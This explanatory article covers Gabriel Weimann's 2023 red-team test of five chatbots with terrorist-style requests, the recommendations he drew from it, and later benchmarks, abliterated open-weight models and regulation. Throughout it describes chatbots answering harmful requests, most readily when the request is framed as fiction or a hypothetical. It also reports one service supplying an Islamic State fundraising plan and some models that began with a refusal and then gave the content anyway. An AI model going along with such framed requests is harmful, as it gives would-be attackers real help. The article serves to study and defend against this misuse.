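# Gabriel Weimann's recommendations to AI developers and governments on terrorist misuse of AI

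## Who is Gabriel Weimann, and what did his team's test of chatbots find?

Gabriel Weimann is an Israeli professor of communication who has studied terrorists' use of the media since the early 1980s. In the summer of 2023, he and a small team sent five chatbot services the kinds of requests a terrorist might make, and the chatbots complied about half the time. CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, published the results in 2024 as *Generating Terror*. In that article and in later writing and interviews, Weimann has urged AI companies to rethink their protections and governments to regulate the technology.

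Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one kind of it, the large language model, which a company trains on large amounts of text so that it can produce more. A model with no further training will continue almost any text, including a request for dangerous instructions, so companies add safeguards. These are extra training, filters, rules and account checks meant to stop the chatbot from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a written instruction meant to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards. By 2023 people were trading jailbreaks openly on forums and code-sharing sites.

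### Weimann and his texts on AI

Weimann took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1981 with a thesis on conversation networks, and his early articles cover election polls and horoscope readers as well as terrorism. His work on terrorism has followed changes in technology. *My Publications* lists an article on press coverage in 1983, the books *Terror on the Internet* (2006) and *Terror in Cyberspace* (2015), and later articles on the dark web, TikTok and, in 2023, the metaverse. He is now a professor at Reichman University, professor emeritus at the University of Haifa, and head of the Media and Terrorism Desk at Reichman's International Institute for Counter-Terrorism, according to the institute's podcast, *(Un)masking the Threat*. Much of his internet research examined what extremists had put online, but in the chatbot study the researchers played the part of terrorists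 themselves. Ynetnews quotes him calling it "one of the most alarming" pieces of research of his career.

His proposals on AI fill few pages. The 2024 article, which he wrote with Alexander Pack, Rachel Sulciner, Joelle Scheinin, Gal Rapaport and David Diaz, mostly describes the experiment and makes a few general recommendations in its conclusion. A later study, "Generative AI and Terrorism", discusses policy at greater length. The Jewish Press summarised it in November 2024 and said it would appear in Weimann's forthcoming book, *AI in Society*, from Oxford University Press.

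That description of the book is probably a mistake. Oxford University Press' *Oxford intersections. AI in society* (2025) is an online collection in eleven sections, edited by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who introduced it in March 2025 in *Approaching AI research and its impact from all angles* (Hacker, 2025). *Invited by the Editor of Oxford Intersections* (2025), a notice from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, mentions an invitation to review an article on AI in terrorism for the collection, which fits, though it names no author. Weimann's own list stops in 2024 and omits the study. It is unclear whether or when the collection published the study.

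Judging by the newspaper's summary, the later study included no new experiment. The summary gives the same figures as in 2023: ten prompts, eight jailbreaks, five services and 2,250 responses. So all of Weimann's proposals about chatbot safeguards are based on a single four-week test.

The remaining source is his interviews, mainly the one in The Media Line's *Terrorists Exploit AI for Propaganda and Operations*. There he is more specific about what he wants from companies and governments, but less precise about what the experiment found.

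### How the test worked

The team wanted to know which requests get past a chatbot's safeguards, and how much jailbreaks help. It found 49 jailbreaks on forums, discussion boards and the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers tried each one on the chatbots and noted whether the service followed the instruction, refused it or gave no response. They also recorded how long each jailbreak took to find and how many lines long it was, because they assumed a malicious user would prefer something short and easy to find. The average length was 26 lines, so they counted anything of 25 lines or fewer as short. Eight jailbreaks were both short and easy to find.

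Next came the requests. From earlier research the team drew five kinds of activity that might interest a terrorist:

- polarising or emotional content, to divide people or stir them up;
- disinformation and misinformation;
- recruitment, which also covered winning followers and support;
- tactical learning, meaning practical knowledge and skills;
- attack planning.

For each kind, the researchers wrote seven direct prompts, which asked for the help outright, and seven indirect ones, which asked for the same help within a story or a hypothetical situation. The team lacked the resources to test all 70 drafts in full, so it cut them to one direct and one indirect prompt for each kind. To choose, the researchers tried all the indirect drafts on the five services, threw out those that drew no response, and picked at random from the rest. They then kept the direct counterpart of each indirect prompt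 they had picked.

The five services were ChatGPT running GPT-4, ChatGPT running the older GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Nova and Perplexity. The team included Nova and Perplexity because they also ran on GPT-4 at the time. If services built on the same model behaved differently, the difference might come from the standards each company applied.

The researchers then sent every prompt with every jailbreak to every service, five times over:

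10 prompts × 8 jailbreaks × 5 services × 5 repetitions = 2,000 responses

They also sent the prompts with no jailbreak attached, as a control:

10 prompts × 5 services × 5 repetitions = 250 responses

Weimann's team tested the chatbots over four weeks in July and August 2023, using accounts under invented names. They opened a new session for each combination so that earlier conversations could not affect later answers. More than two weeks before publication, the team sent the article to the companies whose services it had tested.

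Finally, the researchers sorted the 2,250 responses into three groups. Some were non-responsive, typically refusals. A few were responsive but didn't answer the question. The rest were responsive and relevant, and the team counted these as successes. The success rate is their share of the total.

### What the team found

Overall, 1,129 of the 2,250 responses counted as successes, or 50%. Another 1,065 were non-responsive and 56 missed the point of the question.

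Jailbreaks made almost no difference to the overall success rate, which was 50% with a jailbreak (1,007 of 2,000) and 49% without one (122 of 250). With only 250 controls, chance alone could easily move the second figure by three points, so a gap this small isn't meaningful. The wording of the request did matter, with direct prompts succeeding 35% of the time and indirect prompts 65%.

Press coverage has tended to get this backwards. The Jerusalem Post credited jailbreak techniques with getting the researchers through the platforms' defences, but the controls do not support that. Part of the confusion is over terms. In his interview with The Media Line, Weimann's example of jailbreaking is a user who claims to be writing a novel about a terrorist, which the article classes as an indirect prompt rather than a jailbreak. He also says the team obtained restricted information "in over 50% of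 cases" with such methods. That fits the article's 65% for indirect prompts, if all the information was restricted, but it does not match the figure for jailbreaks.

On these numbers, a company could block every jailbreak on the internet and barely change the result. Weimann's team draws much the same conclusion in CTC Sentinel, warning that focusing on jailbreaks alone would not solve the problem. But the team tested only short jailbreaks that anyone could find quickly, which companies had presumably already seen. The test therefore reveals little about what a skilled attacker with a new method could have done.

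Success also varied a great deal with the kind of request:

| Kind of request | All responses | With a jailbreak | Without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising or emotional content | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| Tactical learning | 61% | 59% | 74% |
| Disinformation and misinformation | 52% | 55% | 33% |
| Attack planning | 30% | 28% | 44% |
| Recruitment | 21% | 22% | 10% |

Weimann's team suggests that the services were reacting to particular words. Prompts about recruitment named a terrorist organisation and mostly failed, while prompts about polarising content contained no such names and mostly succeeded. This is plausible, but the team did not test it, for instance by changing only the names in a prompt. The attack-planning result also doesn't fit this explanation well, because those prompts contained obvious warning words, yet as many as 30% of the responses answered them, which surprised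 the team. Another explanation for part of the pattern is that a question about what divides people is less dangerous than one about an attack, so a chatbot has less reason to refuse it.

Jailbreaks seem to have raised the success rate for propaganda and recruitment and lowered it for attack planning and tactical learning. Weimann's team leaves the reason to future research. Perhaps services treat a familiar jailbreak as a warning sign and refuse questions they would otherwise have answered. The evidence is limited, though, because each figure in the table's right-hand column is based on about 50 responses to just two prompts. One of those figures, 33%, cannot be a share of exactly 50 responses (16 successes would make 32% and 17 would make 34%), so there is a small error in the count.

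The comparison between services may be the most useful part of the experiment. Perplexity had a success rate of 75%, Nova 54%, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 53%, ChatGPT with GPT-4 38% and Bard 31%. Perplexity and Nova also ran on GPT-4, yet the model was about twice as likely to answer through Perplexity as through ChatGPT. Some of that difference may come from Perplexity's purpose as a search tool, since its users expect an answer to everything. But the rates suggest that safeguards don't depend only on the company that trains the model. Weimann's team worries that malicious users would notice the weakest service and go there.

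### What a 50% success rate means

The experiment does not support The Media Line's claim that the platforms "failed to block harmful prompts in 50% of cases", mainly because of how the team defined success.

The team counted any relevant answer as a success, however general. Some answers offered only general guidance, while others were detailed. According to the article, one service supplied a fundraising plan for the Islamic State with suggested wording for social media. The article does not break down the 1,129 successes by level of detail, so a reader cannot tell whether detailed answers made up most of them or a small part.

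Not all the requests were harmful, either. One tactical-learning prompt was a first-aid question about a serious wound, which a hiker or a nurse might ask as well as a terrorist. When a service urged the user to get medical help without answering the question, the team scored the response as not relevant, and it would have scored a full answer as a success. One direct prompt resembled a question a student might ask in a seminar on terrorism. A chatbot that answers questions like these is arguably working as it should. To measure safeguards properly, the team would have needed to rate how harmful each answer was, and ideally to include some innocent questions to see how often the services refused those too.

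The scoring also depended on the researchers' judgement. They report no check on whether two people would have sorted the same response the same way. They also report no check on whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer about tactics would have counted as a success.

Before the experiment, the team discarded draft indirect prompts that drew no response, but it did not screen the direct ones. If "no response" included refusals, as "non-responsive" does in the results, then the remaining indirect prompts had already drawn an answer. That probably raised their 65% success rate and widened the gap between indirect and direct prompts. It would also have raised the overall success rate, because indirect prompts produced exactly half of the responses. The success rate for direct prompts alone was 35%.

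The study was smaller than the number 2,250 suggests, because it used only ten distinct prompts. Sending the same prompt to the same service five times shows how consistent the service is, and adding eight jailbreaks shows how it handles jailbreaks, but neither shows how it would respond to an eleventh question. With only two prompts for each kind of activity, a different random selection could have greatly changed the figures for attack planning or recruitment.

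The authors admit much of this in CTC Sentinel. They call the study an initial step and say that limited resources restricted the number of prompts, jailbreaks and services. They acknowledge that they worked only in English, although terrorism is a global problem and chatbots may behave differently in other languages. They also warn that the results may not be reproducible, because companies keep updating their models and had begun to connect them to the internet. They describe the screening of the indirect prompts in their method but do not list it as a limitation.

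The team also did not compare the chatbots with a web search, which is a little surprising because Weimann has spent some twenty years documenting how much terrorists already do online. If a search would have turned up the same general advice, the chatbots gave little uplift, meaning extra help beyond what a person could get without AI. The experiment shows that chatbots would talk about these subjects, but not whether terrorists gain from that. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a later article in the same journal, finds limited evidence that they have gained much operational capability.

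Weimann told The Media Line in an interview that he had trained eight students, none of them technical experts, to get past the safeguards, and that all eight succeeded. His team's article doesn't describe this exercise, but the claim is consistent with its results, because indirect prompts take no technical skill. Perhaps the finding that holds up best is that, in the summer of 2023, ordinary users could often get an answer by presenting a question as fiction when asking it directly would have failed.

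These percentages describe older models, which companies have since replaced, and Google has dropped the Bard name. The problem seems to persist. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a news report, covers a newer study which suggests that about a third of chatbots might help an extremist who asked in the right way. That figure counts chatbots, while Weimann's counts responses, so the fall from a half to a third does not show progress.

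## What does Weimann ask of AI developers, and have they done it?

Weimann makes his requests to AI companies in a few sentences at the end of the 2024 article and a few more in his interviews. He and his co-authors want companies to reconsider even their most sophisticated safeguards, look beyond jailbreaks, act together as an industry and anticipate misuse. They don't explain how a company should do any of this or what success rate they would accept, so it is hard to tell whether a company has done what they ask. Later tests show whether the weaknesses behind the requests persist, though.

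### The requests and the findings behind them

The call to reconsider safeguards is based on the overall result. Even ChatGPT with GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, answered more than a third of the requests. Some of those requests were harmless, but others were about attack planning, which is enough reason to reconsider the safeguards.

Prompts without a jailbreak worked almost as well as prompts with one, which is why Weimann's team warns against treating jailbreaks as the whole problem. Presenting the request as fiction or as a hypothetical did make a difference, and that is harder for developers to deal with. A company can find and block a popular jailbreak because its text is fixed, but a user can invent any number of stories, and most people who ask a chatbot for help with a thriller are presumably writing one. Refusing all such requests would make a service safer but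 much less useful. Weimann's team gives no advice on where to draw the line.

The team appealed to the whole industry because of what it found when it compared services. Perplexity and Nova ran on the same model as ChatGPT but answered far more often, so one company's stricter safeguards achieve little alone. The team quoted an OpenAI spokesperson on the company's efforts to make its models safer, and wondered whether the rest of the industry felt the same way. It did not say who should have acted on Perplexity and Nova. OpenAI could have demanded more of the companies that built on its model, and those companies could have added more safeguards of their own.

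The 2024 article has little detail on anticipating misuse. Weimann told The Media Line that companies and governments need to consider abuse by terrorists and criminals "from the very beginning". Weimann and Dimant had developed the idea more fully in *The Metaverse and Terrorism* (2023), published a month before the chatbot tests began. The metaverse is a proposed network of shared virtual worlds that people would enter as avatars. Weimann and Dimant compiled eight ways terrorists might use or attack it from existing reports, including recruitment, training and fundraising.

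Their main argument about design is that adding a requirement to a product later is much harder than including it from the start. They wanted police and civil society groups to give designers their requirements while the platforms were still being designed. Examples included a direct way for users to reach moderators or the police, and a standard technical interface through which police could connect to every relevant platform.

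The other proposals were broader. Weimann and Dimant called for partnership between companies and the state, police monitoring of virtual worlds, identity checks before users enter them, and lessons in online security at school and at work. They recognised that monitoring and identification raise questions of privacy and free speech. They also advised companies to involve their safety and risk teams early and to test apps rigorously before launch. That last piece of advice comes from a passage on financial crime, based on a law firm's report, and is mostly about fraud rather than terrorist misuse.

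The advice to engage early applies fairly easily to chatbots. Identity checks are more doubtful, because many people have legitimate reasons to ask a chatbot something in private, and Weimann did not repeat the proposal in the 2024 article. The metaverse is also an awkward example of looking ahead, because Weimann and Dimant themselves noted serious doubts about whether it would succeed and that excitement had already moved to large language models.

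Weimann gave The Media Line two reasons why companies haven't done more. He said that most technology companies are "profit-driven" and put their shareholders ahead of security and ethical safeguards, and that the technology changes so fast that companies have no time to fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. He suggests rewarding companies that build in safeguards without waiting for trouble, which would help if the profit motive is the problem. If the problem is speed, companies would need to test models for longer before releasing them. Weimann cites no spending figures, and his experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

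### Did he recommend red-teaming?

Red-teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Weimann does not name it as a recommendation in the 2024 article or in his interview with The Media Line. He and his co-authors knew the term, because they cite a report by the Red Team Working Group of GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorist use of the internet. The later study, "Generative AI and Terrorism", may recommend it, but the evidence for the study's contents is mostly press summaries, which are too weak a basis for crediting him with the recommendation.

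The experiment itself was a form of red-teaming. The researchers sent the companies an advance copy of the article and offered to discuss concerns and supply more information. They do not report whether any company accepted.

Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, an article for the extremism research network GNET, describes the study as one of only two publicly known academic exercises of this kind focused on terrorism. The other, XGuard, dates from 2025 and used 3,840 prompts. Neither team runs its test regularly. Heath, who has worked as a red-teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends regular red-teaming for terrorist misuse, with experts from inside and outside the companies and some of the results made public. This recommendation follows from Weimann's findings, though Weimann does not make it himself.

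### What later tests have found

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release of 1 July, announced a much larger test, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Tech Against Terrorism is a UN-backed organisation that helps online platforms respond to terrorists, and it paid for the benchmark itself. Its staff tested 27 models and found that around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily turn up.

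Adam Hadley, who directs both the organisation and the benchmark, explains the method in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). His team wrote three versions of each question and asked each version once, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The user stated a harmful purpose in one version, gave no particular purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third. To measure uplift, the team had software run the equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The team then graded how much the model's answer added. Weimann's team made no such comparison, so the benchmark is a clear improvement on this point.

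It is tempting to set this third beside Weimann's 50% and conclude that chatbots have improved. The two tests differ too much for that:

| | Weimann's test, 2023 | Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tested | 5 chatbot services | 27 models |
| Responses | 2,250 | nearly 2,500 |
| Jailbreaks | in 2,000 of the responses | none |
| Requests | 10 prompts, some of them harmless | 26 kinds of misuse, all harmful |
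| What counted | any relevant answer, however general | help beyond a web search |
| Headline result | 50% | about a third |

The figure of almost 2,500 prompts in the press release is, according to Hadley, the number of graded responses from all the models together, or only about 90 per model. The 2026 news report's figure of a third of chatbots probably comes from this benchmark, in which case it is a third of responses rather than of chatbots.

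The share of responses that were not full refusals is a closer match for Weimann's 50%. Tech Against Terrorism puts full refusals at 57%, which leaves 43%. About a tenth of all responses, then, seem to have partly answered without adding much to what a web search would find. Another 15% began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. Even the 43% is a poor comparison, though, because the benchmark included 23 models that anyone can download and only four that users must reach through a company's service. All five of the services Weimann tested were of the second kind.

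The sample also included two models whose safeguards other people had deliberately removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, and these two gave uplift each time they complied, the other 25 would have given it in about 28% of responses. Tech Against Terrorism calls its overall figure a conservative floor, because a real user could rephrase a question or keep asking. That is fair for the questions it tested, but they covered only about a sixth of the misuses on its list, and only in English. The average could rise or fall as it adds the rest.

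The benchmark's most useful result for judging Weimann's recommendations is that models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Weimann's direct and indirect prompts had shown a similar pattern, but the newer evidence is stronger because Hadley's team kept the technical content identical and changed only the stated reason. Three years after Weimann's test, many models' compliance still depended heavily on what users said about themselves.

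Results also varied by model, which supports the appeal to the whole industry. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with the two stripped models. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

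A smaller test had more encouraging results. In *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a February 2026 briefing from the London security institute RUSI, Blazakis put two requests to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. One asked for fundraising material for Hamas. The other asked which businesses in a particular New Jersey county would be good for laundering drug money, and said the answer was for a novel. All three chatbots refused both requests.

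The second request had nothing to do with terrorism, but it is the more interesting one here because it used the fictional framing that worked so often in 2023. It failed all three times. The fiction was thin, however, since a novelist would not need a list of real local businesses. Blazakis describes both requests as overt and the results as illustrative, and points out that a real fundraiser would pose as a charity. The test provides little evidence about disguised requests, but it shows that three leading companies had blocked the obvious ones. That matters because in 2023 one service had answered a request for help with Islamic State fundraising.

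All these tests rely on single questions, but someone drifting towards violence might talk to a chatbot for weeks. The Christchurch Call Foundation and its partner Digital Public Square are building a benchmark for that situation. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes how the testers simulate a vulnerable user, hold a whole conversation with the chatbot and score its replies.

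### Terrorism in companies' risk frameworks

Large AI companies also publish frameworks that set out which severe dangers they look for in a new model and how they will respond, so these are a fair place to check whether companies anticipate terrorist misuse. Heath examined OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. He says that companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts against human wishes, and that none of the three frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's comes closest, because it names terrorists among the people who might misuse a model to make weapons of mass destruction.

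Terrorism does come up in other documents. All three companies ban it in their usage policies. Heath also checked system cards, the reports companies publish on how they tested a particular model. OpenAI listed extremism among the forbidden content it tested for in GPT-5.5, and Anthropic used it as a red-teaming scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Heath found nothing similar in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so outsiders can't tell how many of Weimann's concerns the tests covered.

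There is a reasonable defence of the frameworks. Their subject is catastrophe, and most terrorist attacks involve knives, guns, vehicles or simple bombs and kill far fewer people than an engineered disease could. A company might sensibly leave those to its ordinary safety training. Tech Against Terrorism disagrees and wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a category of its own before release. (It offers to help them do so, and Heath runs a company that turns red-teaming results into governance advice, so both have an interest in the answer.)

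The benchmark offers mixed evidence that companies neglect whatever their frameworks leave out. The low refusal rates for knives and firearms fit that idea, but models did just as badly on improvised chemical weapons, and the frameworks do cover chemical weapons. Most of the 27 models also came from companies other than the three Heath studied, and Claude ranked among the safest although Anthropic has no separate category for terrorism. Adding such a category may matter less than whether a company tests for ordinary attacks at all.

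Developers have made more formal progress on industry-wide action. Heath reports that nearly all the AI labs, or their parent companies, have joined GIFCT, and GIFCT (2025) describes a working group that has drawn up shared good practice for AI safety products. But membership has not yet produced consistent results across models.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can no longer supervise or update every copy. Weimann's team tested no open-weight models, and in its requests to developers it mostly assumes that they keep control of their models. If OpenAI reconsiders its safeguards, it can change ChatGPT for every user, and it can close suspicious accounts. The maker of an open-weight model can improve the next version, but the old one stays in circulation, and people who run it on their own computers have no account that the maker could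 close.

The safeguards may not last either, because people have found ways to remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse, a process called abliteration. The two abliterated models in the benchmark were freely available online, and Hadley reports that people have abliterated some large models within days of release. The process doesn't always work cleanly, and it can make a model perform worse. The biggest models are too large to run on home computers, although a company could host an abliterated one for paying users.

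For a developer of open-weight models, almost everything depends on what happens before release, so Weimann's request to anticipate abuse matters most. Hadley makes this request more specific by asking developers to try to remove their own safeguards before they publish a model, and to report what happened. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, he wants the developer to restrict or cancel the release. In July 2026 he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, also found large differences in safety practice and no common standard for when or how to release these models. A better solution would be a model that stops working properly once someone removes its safeguards, but according to Hadley no open-weight developer has convincingly demonstrated one.

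Even while the safeguards are in place, their quality varies. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, scored the safeguards of a sample of open-source models. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 lowest, with 57. Google's Bard had been the strictest service in Weimann's test, so the strictness of a company's chatbot may be a poor guide to the safeguards in its open-source models.

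These critics need not oppose open models altogether. Hadley does not, because such models let organisations keep their data private and let countries without a leading AI company run capable systems of their own. Even Broekaret and Clarke, who expect AI to make the more likely kinds of terrorist activity only moderately worse, name open-source models as one of two issues that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook.

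Weimann's team wanted the industry to act together, and open-weight models also bring more companies into that industry. Hadley would extend responsibility to the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them for customers, and would have those companies check who is using stripped models on a large scale. Weimann's results for Perplexity and Nova offer some support for this, since they suggest that a company between the developer and the user can greatly affect what the user gets. Such checks would still not reach someone running a downloaded stripped model at home.

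## What does Weimann ask of governments and joint bodies, and what exists?

"Governments need to step in and regulate," Weimann told The Media Line. He does not expect AI companies to solve the problem of terrorist misuse by themselves. He also wants companies, states and researchers to work more closely together, and security agencies to use AI against terrorists. Some of this cooperation existed before he called for it, but very few laws deal specifically with terrorists' use of AI.

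### The proposals

Weimann's fullest proposals to governments are in the later study, "Generative AI and Terrorism". Only a press account of them seems to be public, in The Jewish Press, so some of the wording may be the newspaper's rather than his. According to that account, he wants regulation to have three goals:

- a better understanding of generative AI and its risks;
- good practice that reduces the abuse of chatbots;
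- incentives for companies, and enforcement of the rules.

These recommendations set out aims but don't specify which companies the rules would cover, what those companies would have to do or who would check. A government could claim to have met the first goal by commissioning a report and the second by publishing guidance. The third would cost somebody money and most needs detail.

Weimann suggested in the interview that companies that act early should be rewarded, but he gave no examples of rewards. A government might offer tax relief, favour safer companies when it buys software, or limit the liability of companies that meet an agreed standard. These rewards would work differently. Limited liability, for instance, would reward a company for meeting the standard even if the standard was poor.

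The study also proposes what The Jewish Press calls offensive measures. Security agencies would use AI to watch online activity continuously, find terrorists and their supporters, and disrupt their propaganda and recruitment. They would also combine historical data, social media records and other intelligence to predict attacks.

Weimann and Katharina von Knop had already called for monitoring at least 15 years before the chatbot test, in *Applying the Notion of Noise to Countering Online Terrorism* (2008). They borrowed the term "noise" from communication theory, where it means anything that interferes with a message on its way to the receiver. They wanted governments to add noise to terrorists' communication instead of censoring the internet, and they grouped the methods as monitoring, using and disrupting. Prediction seems to be the main addition since then. Monitoring and disruption can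 conflict, because an agency that shuts down a channel can no longer watch it.

The 2024 article recommends that academics, technology companies and the security community work together, mainly to raise awareness and develop better protections. In the interview, Weimann calls this "P&P", for public-private cooperation. The later study adds policymakers and international organisations as partners. None of the three sources proposes a new institution.

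### Can AI predict attacks?

Prediction is the most doubtful of these proposals, because attackers are so rare. Even an accurate tool would mostly flag innocent people. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show the size of the problem. Suppose that an agency screens ten million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its tool flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

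| | Everyone | Everyone, with a better tool | People already under investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Planning an attack | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the innocent | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Attackers flagged | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 100,000 | about 10,000 | about 20 |
| Flags that are correct | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 110 | nearly half |

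In the first case, police would have to check about 1,100 people for each attacker they found, and the tool would still miss ten attackers. If the tool wrongly flagged a tenth as many innocent people, police would have far fewer people to check, but more than 99% of the flags would still be wrong.

Using predictions to flag people for a closer look, rather than for arrest, is reasonable if the list is short. But at an hour per person, 100,000 checks would keep more than 50 analysts busy for a year, and they might miss better leads in the meantime.

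A stronger reply is that agencies should use such tools only on people they already have reason to suspect. This works much better because one in 100 of those people is planning an attack, instead of one in 100,000 (last column). But the tool is then never used on the other 80 attackers, who may be the people an agency most wants help finding.

Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper raised another difficulty in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). Banks can train software to spot card fraud because they have records of huge numbers of past frauds. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so software has much less of a pattern to find. Newer AI can read messages as well as match records, which may help when someone states an intention openly, but it still has few past attacks to learn from. Agencies might do better with a more modest kind of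 prediction, such as noticing that a terrorist channel has begun to discuss a particular event. The press account of Weimann's study does not make clear which kind of prediction he means.

Even a perfect tool would raise privacy objections. To screen ten million people, an agency first has to collect data on them, and nearly all of them are innocent. If they knew, some would presumably avoid searching for or writing about terrorism, including students and journalists. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says AI will strengthen counterterrorism, but often "at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties". It calls for safeguards and oversight.

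Weimann and Dimant raised this issue when they proposed police monitoring of virtual worlds, and Weimann discusses the ethics of AI in counterterrorism on the ICT podcast. But the published account of his proposals includes no safeguards, such as warrants, time limits on keeping data or a way to challenge a mistaken flag. Combining everyone's social media records with secret intelligence would be much more intrusive than watching public channels that terrorists are known to use, which is close to what researchers like Weimann have done for years.

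### Cooperation: GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism

Much of the cooperation that Weimann asks for already happens through two organisations. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, and it now has more than 35 member companies. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, which Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief, compare to digital fingerprints. It works like this:

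1. A member company finds a terrorist image or video, and its software turns the file into a hash, a short string of characters.
2. The company adds the hash to the database. It does not have to pass on the file itself.
3. Other members compute hashes for the files on their own services and look for matches.
4. If there is a match, each company decides under its own rules whether to remove the file.

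With the simplest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so a trivial edit prevents a match. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture looks similar. PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. Software can catch resized or slightly altered copies by treating two images as the same if only a few dozen of those digits differ.

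Generative AI weakens the system in two ways. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* describes how someone could turn one image into thousands of variants, each different enough to avoid a match. A company could accept looser matches, but it would then remove more innocent pictures. Generative AI can also produce completely new material, which is even harder to catch because nobody has hashed it yet. The problem predates chatbots to some extent. Saltman and Gilmour report that people have laid cartoon characters over the victims in footage of the 2019 Christchurch attacks, partly to avoid detection.

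Hashes can still identify exact and near copies of known files, including AI-made propaganda once somebody has found it. To catch new material, platforms need tools that recognise what a file means or how it spreads. Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli cybersecurity expert interviewed alongside Weimann, prefers to look at how it spreads. He argues that if a message gets a million views within seconds, machines are probably spreading it, whatever it contains. This approach could help against organised campaigns, but not against one person posting to a small group.

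None of this deals with what Weimann tested. When a chatbot answers a question in private, there may be no public post to hash. GIFCT's database was built for platforms that host other people's material, so AI companies need different tools, such as filters on prompts.

Tech Against Terrorism works directly with platforms, many of them small, and is not a membership body for large companies. It tracks where terrorists publish online and alerts the services that host the material. It also thinks generative AI could provide moderation tools for platforms that cannot afford to develop their own. It has since extended its work to AI models with the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

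GIFCT addressed AI more directly in 2025. Its working groups had 178 participants from 40 countries, of whom 38% came from technology companies, 23% from governments and 39% from civil society, including academics. This is very close to the mix Weimann recommends. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft took part in at least one group, but OpenAI is not on the published list.

The near-term plan in GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) is a central hub where members can follow threats, share warning signs and test models against common scenarios. In the medium term, GIFCT wants to trace how terrorist campaigns move people from one platform to another, starting with pilots on propaganda and recruitment. Its longer-term plans include matching safety measures to existing regulations and supporting testing in more languages and regions.

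Common scenarios would help because Weimann's test and later ones are hard to compare. Tracing people across platforms raises the same privacy problem as state monitoring. GIFCT aims to address this by looking for patterns without exposing anyone's identity and by limiting access to vetted partners. The pilots will need to test whether this is possible in practice, because following a person between services usually requires some way of recognising them. The working group also found that the quality of red-teaming varies drastically and that safety measures can rarely stop determined misuse.

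Saltman and Gilmour, who both work for GIFCT, also recommend that experienced AI companies tell smaller ones what works, and that researchers compare terrorists' use of AI with the same activity done without it. They want governments to guide companies on how to judge whether an AI's answer contributed to an act of violence. This is more specific than anything Weimann has published on cooperation.

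There is no sign that he influenced either organisation. The GIFCT report his team cited came out before the team's article, so the influence may have run the other way. Saltman and Gilmour's long reading list, which is mostly GIFCT's own publications, does not include him.

### Regulation in the EU

The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, noted in March 2024 that few official responses to AI focused much on terrorists. That is still largely true. In its article, Weimann's team welcomed two measures, the EU's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden, both about AI in general.

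The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2025, their makers have had to document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. They must also explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. This last duty is relevant to Weimann's results for Perplexity and Nova, but it does not require anyone to add safeguards.

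Makers of the most powerful models must also red-team them, assess and reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An official code of practice names four risks that companies should always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Like the companies' own frameworks, the code does not treat terrorism as a separate risk. It clearly covers a terrorist's request for help with a nerve agent, but probably not with a knife attack.

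Even so, the Act comes closest to Weimann's three goals. It promotes good practice, and the maker of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also offers a mild incentive, because companies that sign the code have a simpler way to show that they comply.

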